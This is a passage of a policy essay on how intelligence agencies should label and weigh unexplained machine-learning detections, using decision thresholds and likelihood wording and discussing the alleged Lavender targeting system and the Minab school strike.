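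McMahon deliberately limits the paragraph to generative tools. He leaves out the mass of data that agencies process with machine learning because analysts often don't know whether software sorted or filtered the information they search, so they could not truthfully declare it. This makes the rule workable, but it also exempts both the launcher model and the ship model. The exemption does little harm where a person checks the output. It is harder to defend for the ship model, whose "processed data" contains the whole judgment. The rule would cover a language model's one-paragraph summary of the flag but not the flag itself.

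An article in the CIA's journal in June 2026 also focuses on generative AI. It recommends that products separate what a machine contributed from what people did, and that agencies keep audit logs and review cases in which machine-derived judgments led to mistakes. These proposals would be easy to extend to detections. The logs would be particularly useful in the case of the ship, since they would show which version of the model had flagged it.

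The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), bill S.4615, to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The committee's version would require a label on AI outputs in intelligence that could help direct lethal attacks. The label would name the system, describe the task it performed, and give a contact who can answer questions about its data and performance. It would have to stay visible to everyone who later handles the material. It would not have to include an error rate, but readers would know that a model was used and whom to ask about it, even if the report said only "imagery shows".

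For other intelligence, the bill provides only for a study of whether agencies should mark information that AI has generated or materially changed. It would also have agencies review how they test AI, and would start research into how AI might cause unintended escalation, including through automated image classification and uses that leave too little time for independent verification. Section 603 deals with analytic standards for all-source products, so those standards may change.

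Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards for AI in cybersecurity and other technology tools. The framework's stated purpose is faster adoption. Nothing in the article suggests that the framework will specify what analysts must be able to explain.

### A British duty to use the machine

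Britain created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment after Lord Butler's review of the Iraq intelligence. Under the office's Common Analytical Standards, analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) argue that if AI demonstrably yields insights that other methods can't, an agency that chooses not to use it breaches the principle of comprehensive coverage. They wrote the study at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. This is their interpretation of the standards, and the wording they cite doesn't mention a duty to use AI.

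The argument has some force. An agency that left a million satellite scenes unread, when a tested model could have picked out the 200 most worth opening, would struggle to call its coverage comprehensive. But somebody has to demonstrate that the insights are real, which is much harder for the ship than for the launcher. An analyst who has a duty to consider a flag also doesn't have to believe it. He covers the ship comprehensively if he follows up the flag and reports what he finds.

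Hughes and colleagues also say that AI can worsen coverage by searching the same data repeatedly while analysts neglect other data. They think opacity makes it harder to keep analysis objective, clear and auditable, and they suggest that using an opaque model is an unnecessary risk when an explainable method could answer the question fully. So the standards contain arguments on both sides, and the requirement that analysis be comprehensive doesn't override the requirement that it be auditable.

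### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

The same study is one of the few attempts to find out what decision-makers want from such intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election. The assessments they received drew on the outputs of a fictional machine-learning classifier.

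The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more closely than officials usually examine other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from something a person could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify that an event had happened than to determine its cause. They thought its outputs were useful for starting an investigation but not enough on their own to justify high-stakes action.

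Only a minority of participants asked for technical details, such as how the engineers had trained and tested the model. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and the others could not take part in some of it. One participant admitted knowing "so little about AI" that deciding felt impossible. More information would have helped only some of these officials, so the researchers recommend a plain assessment with a technical annex on request, and short expert briefings before important decisions.

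Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model nobody can interpret should not be the sole basis for a strategic decision, at least for now. That is sensible, but the exercise gives it limited support. The sixteen participants knew that researchers were watching them, and the classifier didn't exist, so it had no real track record to inspect. The study describes no comparison group that received the same judgments from a human source. It also left out attacks on AI systems and decisions below the strategic level. The officials' reactions show what they would accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. In a real case, they might have been just as uneasy about an excellent model, or have become comfortable with a mediocre one after using it for a year.

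The researchers write that officials may want less assurance as AI becomes familiar, and that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But familiarity doesn't reduce a model's error rate, so it would be better to drop the briefings when the record justifies it.

### "Likely", with low confidence

Analysts might hope to deal with these difficulties by choosing their words well. US rules have them express both how likely a judgment is to be true and how confident they are in the basis for it. ODNI's likelihood scale has seven steps, each tied to a range of percentages, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. Confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument, and how well the analyst understands the topic. British analysts make the same distinction with a Probability Yardstick and an Analytical Confidence Rating.

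A track record translates directly into the language of likelihood, as some of the detections discussed so far show.

| Detection | Chance that it is right | US term |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher flag in a million scenes, 1% false alarm rate | 0.9% | Below the scale, which starts at 1% |
| Launcher flag in a million scenes, 0.01% false alarm rate | 49% | Roughly even chance |
| Launcher flag near a garrison, 1% false alarm rate | 83% | Very likely |
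| Ship flag on the route where navies boarded 60 ships | 75% | Likely |
| Launcher scene that two models with unrelated errors both flag | 99.99% | Above the scale, which ends at 99% |

By the directive's criteria, the analyst would naturally rate his confidence in the ship judgment as low, because the judgment depends on one source, includes no argument about the ship itself, and doesn't draw on his knowledge of shipping. The directive also requires him to state his confidence level and the likelihood in separate sentences.

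Whether it is honest to call a judgment "likely" with "low confidence" depends on why the confidence is low. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that the word "confidence" covers three separate things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information might change it. For most judgments, all three probably support the same level of confidence, but for a well-calibrated, unexplained detection they can support different levels.

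Suppose a war made it possible to check 2,000 earlier flags for launchers under netting, and 1,500 of them were right. This morning's flag comes from the same kind of scene and the same version of the model, and nobody can see anything in the image. The evidence is reliable, and reasonable people could hardly put the probability outside 73% to 77%. But if a patrol lifted the netting, the probability would jump to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. "Low confidence" would correctly describe how much the probability could change, but would give the false impression that the evidence was weak and the range of reasonable estimates wide. A reader would probably think the analyst was guessing, and might read "likely" as "perhaps".

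The same words are closer to the truth for the ship. Sixty boardings put the model's accuracy between 62% and 85%, which covers parts of both "likely" and "very likely". If the navies mostly boarded ships they already suspected, the true figure could be 37%, which is "unlikely" on the scale. The analyst should have low confidence in the 75% itself, and this reason for doubt would remain even if he could explain the flag.

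Hughes and colleagues propose a rating that could add to the confusion. Analysts would reduce a model's technical measurements to its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" to help them choose both the likelihood term and the confidence statement. An analyst might then write "likely" because the model is right 75% of the time, and lower his confidence because it is wrong 25% of the time, counting the same fact against the judgment twice. It would be cleaner to let accuracy determine the likelihood, and to let the size, age and relevance of the model's record affect the confidence.

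"High confidence" would be no better for the netted launcher. It would suggest that the analyst could defend the judgment if someone questioned it, and that he didn't expect a single new fact to overturn it. The trouble lies in using one word for all of this, and the directive doesn't oblige him to stop at one word. It tells analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty and to name what would change it. For the ship he could write:

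> The ship probably transferred cargo on Tuesday night. This judgment rests on an automated detection that we cannot explain. Navies boarded 60 ships that the same model had flagged on this route last year, and 45 had transferred cargo, but we do not know how they chose which ships to board. We have low confidence in the judgment for both reasons. An inspection of the ship would probably show whether it transferred cargo.

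This wording is longer than "likely" and "low confidence", and somebody will be tempted to cut it before it reaches the minister. But with it, the analyst openly reports the flag as second-hand, as Matilda should have reported Nancy's diagnosis, and the minister knows in advance which questions the analyst can't answer.

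## How much may rest on an unexplained detection at each stage

The minister who reads that paragraph still has to decide what to do about the ship. She could ask for a satellite photograph or ask a navy to board. The model's detection is equally likely to be right either way, but an unnecessary photograph does little harm, while boarding an innocent ship at night can injure sailors and start a quarrel with its home country. She may therefore rely on the model more when requesting a photograph than when requesting a boarding.

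### The threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on a true flag brings a gain B, acting on a false one brings a loss C, and doing nothing counts as zero. If the flag has a probability p of being right, the average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so it pays to act when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

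In the launcher search with the original model, only 0.9% of the 10,089 flags were right. If finding a launcher is worth 200 two-minute looks, or nearly seven hours of an analyst's time, a flag deserves a look when its chance of being right is above 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. Every flag therefore deserves a look, since 0.9% is above that threshold. Checking them all finds 90 launchers, worth 18,000 looks, and wastes 9,999 looks on empty scenes.

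A strike requires more certainty. If hitting the wrong thing does 20 times as much harm as destroying a launcher does good, the probability that a flag is right must be at least 20 ÷ 21, or just over 95%. Even near the garrisons, where 83% of flags were right, a flag alone would not be enough to justify a strike.

Nobody can measure B and C for a strike, and people will disagree about them. But the formula can still be used in reverse, to work out what a decision to act implies about their ratio. Someone who acts at probability p is treating C as at most p ÷ (1 − p) times B. A commander who strikes whenever he is 90% sure is therefore assuming that hitting the wrong people is at most nine times as bad as hitting the right ones is good, and he may not want to defend that ratio once someone has stated it.

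The formula also needs a reliable value of p. If boarding an innocent ship does twice as much harm as a correct boarding does good, the threshold is 67%. Last year's figure of 75% is above that, but the true figure could be 37%, well below it, if the navies mostly boarded ships they already suspected. For a photograph the difference hardly matters, since both figures are far above its threshold. An agency can therefore rely on a rough record when a mistake would do little harm, but it needs a good one when the harm would be serious.

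### From a second look to a strike

An agency can use a flag in five main ways, each committing it further than the last. The smallest commitment is to point a sensor or an analyst at the spot. If the flag is wrong, the agency has wasted some time but has made no claim about the launcher or the ship.

An unexplained detection can also be enough to open an inquiry, such as assigning two analysts to the ship for a week and asking an ally for port records. This takes more of the agency's time, and it can harm outsiders. If the NSA had used its courier software to choose whose phones to monitor, a false detection would have meant spying on an innocent person. The estimate of C should include the harm to that person.

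Next, it can use the flag to support a judgment that has other evidence. Suppose the clerk's report on its own makes a transfer of cargo 40% likely. To combine the two, the analyst needs the flag's likelihood ratio, the number by which a flag multiplies the odds of a transfer. He can't work this out from the flag's 75% success rate without knowing how common transfers are. If one ship in five on the route transfers cargo, the ratio is 12, and the report and the flag together make a transfer 89% likely, provided their errors are unrelated. If only one ship in 20 does, the ratio is 57 and the combined probability is 97%.

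Calling the flag "support" can understate its role. On the US scale, it raises the transfer from "unlikely" to at least "very likely". An analyst can check how much a flag contributes by removing it and seeing whether his likelihood term changes. If the term moves by more than one step, he should treat the flag as though the judgment rested on it alone.

Basing a reported judgment on a flag alone, as in the paragraph the minister read, is a still greater commitment. The greatest is an action nobody can undo, such as using force or publicly accusing the ship's owner of running weapons.

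The threshold formula works for looking, inquiring and using force. It fits reports less well, because an analyst who writes "likely" at 75% has made no mistake if the flag turns out to be wrong. He may also not know what his readers will do, or how much an error would harm them. He has to get the probability right and tell them how well he knows it.

### What an agency should show first

These five uses combine published proposals, none of which contains the whole scheme. Hughes and colleagues come closest, since the officials in their exercise would investigate because of an AI output but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. Other proposals concern the conditions a flag should meet before anyone relies on it more.

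One condition is a good record on cases like the current one. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay not yet peer-reviewed, recommends that analysts ask whether the data behind a tool are comparable enough to the data in their own case. It adds that some intelligence questions concern events without precedent, for which comparable data may not exist. A flag about such an event can still prompt a look, but the tool has no record that would justify more. Records also go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases.

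A higher threshold requires a longer record. A 95% threshold requires 59 checked flags without an error, the same number as for a sensitivity of 95%. If a mistaken strike does 99 times as much harm as a correct strike does good, the threshold is 99%, and the agency needs 299 checked flags without an error.

It also has to account for deception. The same essay lists deliberate falsification among the explanations analysts should examine, and warns that people look less critically at an output that matches their expectations. ODNI's sourcing rules also mention deception. The launcher search shows why this matters most before a strike. A scene that two models with unrelated errors both flag is 99.99% likely to contain a launcher, which in theory is easily enough. But if the army puts out 100 decoys and the same 80 fool both models, both will flag those 80 along with 90 launchers, and the probability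 falls to 53%.

Corroboration should therefore come from something the same decoys would not fool. The officials Hughes and colleagues studied wanted it from a source a person can interpret, and the US military's rule for missile warning calls for two different kinds of information. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up whatever time the AI saved.

Finally, a flag should carry a mark of its machine origin wherever it goes. NGA's label, ODNI's disclosure rule and the Senate intelligence committee's bill each go some way towards this. Hughes and colleagues warn that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources, and their participants generally agreed that a finished product need only state that AI had played a part. The worry about detail is reasonable for a minister's two-page brief, but the mark should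 stay in databases and working files, where someone may later mistake a flag for an established fact.

The table combines these conditions, using invented gains and losses. Each use also needs everything listed for the uses above it.

| Use of the flag | Loss against gain | Chance of being right needed | What the agency should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking again | 1 to 200 | 0.5% | A mark of machine origin |
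| Opening an inquiry | 1 to 10 | 9% | A record from broadly similar cases |
| Supporting a judgment | Depends on the reader | None fixed | A record from closely matching cases, and other evidence that doesn't share the flag's errors |
| Carrying a judgment alone | Depends on the reader | None fixed | A check for deception, and wording that admits nothing else supports the judgment |
| Using force | 20 to 1 | 95% | An independent source |

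A judgment can rest on a flag alone only if the condition about other evidence is dropped, and the agency has to make up for that by being candid about it. Requiring an independent source before using force is stricter than the formula, which would allow a strike based on any single model's detection if the model had a good enough record. The stricter rule is justified because a model's past record can't account for a deception that an enemy has prepared for this occasion.

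### Lavender

The best-known allegation that an army skipped these steps concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for killing. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said officers had checked several hundred of its selections by hand, found about 90% of them right, and then received approval to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man.

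The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Neither account comes with records that an outsider could check, so the story remains an allegation.

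If the officers are right, Lavender's output was almost the only basis for killing people. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and anyone who treated that as good enough was accepting one person wrongly marked for every nine marked correctly. The 90% figure also measured whether people had links to Hamas, not whether they were fighters.

The formula also leaves out bystander deaths. Abraham's sources said that the army had been willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant, which the army also disputed. Bystanders die whether or not the flag is right, so their deaths reduce B. If they outweigh what the attack gains, B is negative, and no degree of accuracy could justify the attack.

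### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the strike, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that US forces had not adequately verified the intelligence they acted on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, and had failed to update their targeting information. As reported, these findings concern verification, and the mission did not attribute a role to AI.

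The Pentagon said in October that its own investigation was ongoing, while unnamed sources said officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what the public knows about AI's part therefore comes from anonymous sources.

More than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg, whose account appears in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a separate system. The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying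 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that sources who spoke earlier had blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the new walls and the separate entrance or had failed to record what public sources said about the school. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The two accounts are compatible, because people made the original mistake and other people may have trusted software to catch it.

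Press reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Palantir built into the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), it helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Neither these reports nor any published official finding shows that a model classified the school as a barracks.

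Minab is still relevant to machine detections because it shows that a label can stay in a database after it stops being true. The entry was correct when the site was military, but it remained even as children's playgrounds appeared in satellite pictures. A machine detection could also come to be treated as fact, with less evidence behind it from the start. For example, someone might record "possible launcher, automated detection", a second database might drop the last two words, and a year later a planner might find the place listed as a launcher site. Hughes and colleagues describe a related danger with an invented example, in which an AI-based report of an imminent attack continues to influence decision-makers after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

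An agency could counter this by giving each entry an expiry date and recording when someone last checked it against a new image. A planner would then have to renew an expired entry before using it for a strike.

### When the software raises no objection

The staff who relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence received no flag. They could have known what that meant only if someone had measured how often the system detected such errors.

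After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. One person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not measure how many they miss. The Pentagon could find out by planting outdated entries among real ones and counting how many the tools catch. If they catch 95%, and 10 of an operation's 1,000 targets are outdated, they would still miss an average of one outdated target every two operations.

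The number is realistic, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken staff in earlier conflicts, officials told Bloomberg, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the Minab site. Albergotti describes another check that uses computer vision to compare new pictures of a site with old ones. But reviewers would normally have asked for it only after noticing something odd themselves, and his sources did not know whether anyone had.

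Fast software can also remove the pauses in which people notice things. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system marks a detected object with a yellow box, and that a user can select the object, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike without leaving the program. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the process had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Much of that work was surely wasteful, but moving a detection by hand between systems at least gave someone a reason to read it. One of the British officials interviewed by Hughes and colleagues wanted "meaningful bumps in the road" where people could question a machine's output.

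CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, because people can still validate the labels. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has also said that humans make the final decisions about strikes. Both may be right that a person makes the final decision, but how much rests on the detection depends on what else that person has seen and whether he has time to refuse.

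### If a flag decides where everyone looks

Someone could object that the division into five uses is artificial. Once an agency points its satellites at flagged places, nearly all its later evidence will come from those places. By the time an analyst writes an assessment, he will have plenty of support for the flag and nothing about the places nobody photographed. Hughes and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which a biased model influences what an agency collects and then assigns higher confidence to its own predictions on the new data.

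The objection is largely right about agencies that let one model direct all their surveillance. Checking a single location commits an agency to little, but when the model chooses every location, the agency is in effect assuming that the model is right about where the enemy is.

The threshold formula makes this worse. In the original search, the unflagged scenes contained 10 launchers, or about one per 99,000 scenes. This is so far below the 0.5% threshold that the formula would never justify opening an unflagged scene. But the formula counts only the chance of finding a launcher, not what analysts could learn about the model by checking. Suppose the army has found a new way to park its launchers, and the unflagged scenes now contain 500. The flags wouldn't reveal this, but six analysts opening unflagged scenes at random would have about an even chance of finding a launcher on the first day,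 if they could recognise it.

An agency should set aside some of its analysts and satellite passes for places the model didn't choose, and keep that share intact when work piles up. It could pick some of these places at random and let regional experts pick the rest without seeing the model's flags. If the experts keep finding things the model missed, the agency will have found a weakness in the model that following up on flags could not reveal.

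### The cost of waiting

The other objection is that checks take time, and a launcher can drive away or fire while the agency looks for a second source.

Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule in 1980 to cover doctors who could order a test before treating. The same reasoning applies to a commander. Suppose a launcher is 97% likely to be real, B is 1 and C is 20. Striking now gains him 0.97 − 0.03 × 20, or 0.37, on average. Waiting for a conclusive check gains him 0.97 times the chance that the launcher will still be there. Waiting is better unless the launcher has more than a 62% chance of getting away, so he should usually check first even though 97% is above the 95% threshold.

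The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, leads to a similar result in a different way. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, however good their average record is.

The commander reported to be in Minab might have left, but the building could not move. The playground had been visible for years, and anyone preparing the target list could have checked it before the war. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time.

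The case for acting early is much stronger for warnings. If a false alarm wastes a morning of soldiers' work, and a true one does 50 times as much good by saving lives, a warning is worth acting on once the probability that the threat is real reaches about 2%. The sender should therefore pass the flag on at once, without waiting for an independent source, say that it came from a machine and is unlikely to be right, and look for corroboration afterwards. The difficulty is that at 2% people will take shelter unnecessarily about 49 times for every real threat, and they may stop responding to warnings before a true one arrives.

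The US Army's investigation of an attack in Kuwait shows how hard it is to decide when to end a warning. An Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba on 1 March 2026. They had been in bunkers from seven that morning until a loudspeaker announced "all clear" at about 9:38. The drone hit their command post roughly 20 minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army found that radar had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded.

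That was a radar, and nothing suggests that a learned model was involved, but people leave shelter because of an empty screen whether or not a model produced it. If leaving the bunker too soon is 1,000 times as bad as spending another hour in it, soldiers should stay while the chance of an attack in that hour is above 0.1%. The chance was probably higher than that on the second day of a war, but they could not have stayed underground for weeks.

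The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect them, but some of the soldiers dispute this. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, they told reporters that they had seen intelligence before the war placing the site on an Iranian target list, and that the buildings had no protection against drones. Stronger walls and roofs would have been a sensible response to an uncertain warning. They would have cost money even if no attack came, but they would not have depended on a radar or on anyone's patience.

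The minister could similarly ask officials at the next port to compare the ship's cargo with its papers, instead of sending a boarding party at night. If a needless inspection there does half as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold for acting is 33%, and even the pessimistic figure of 37% is above that.
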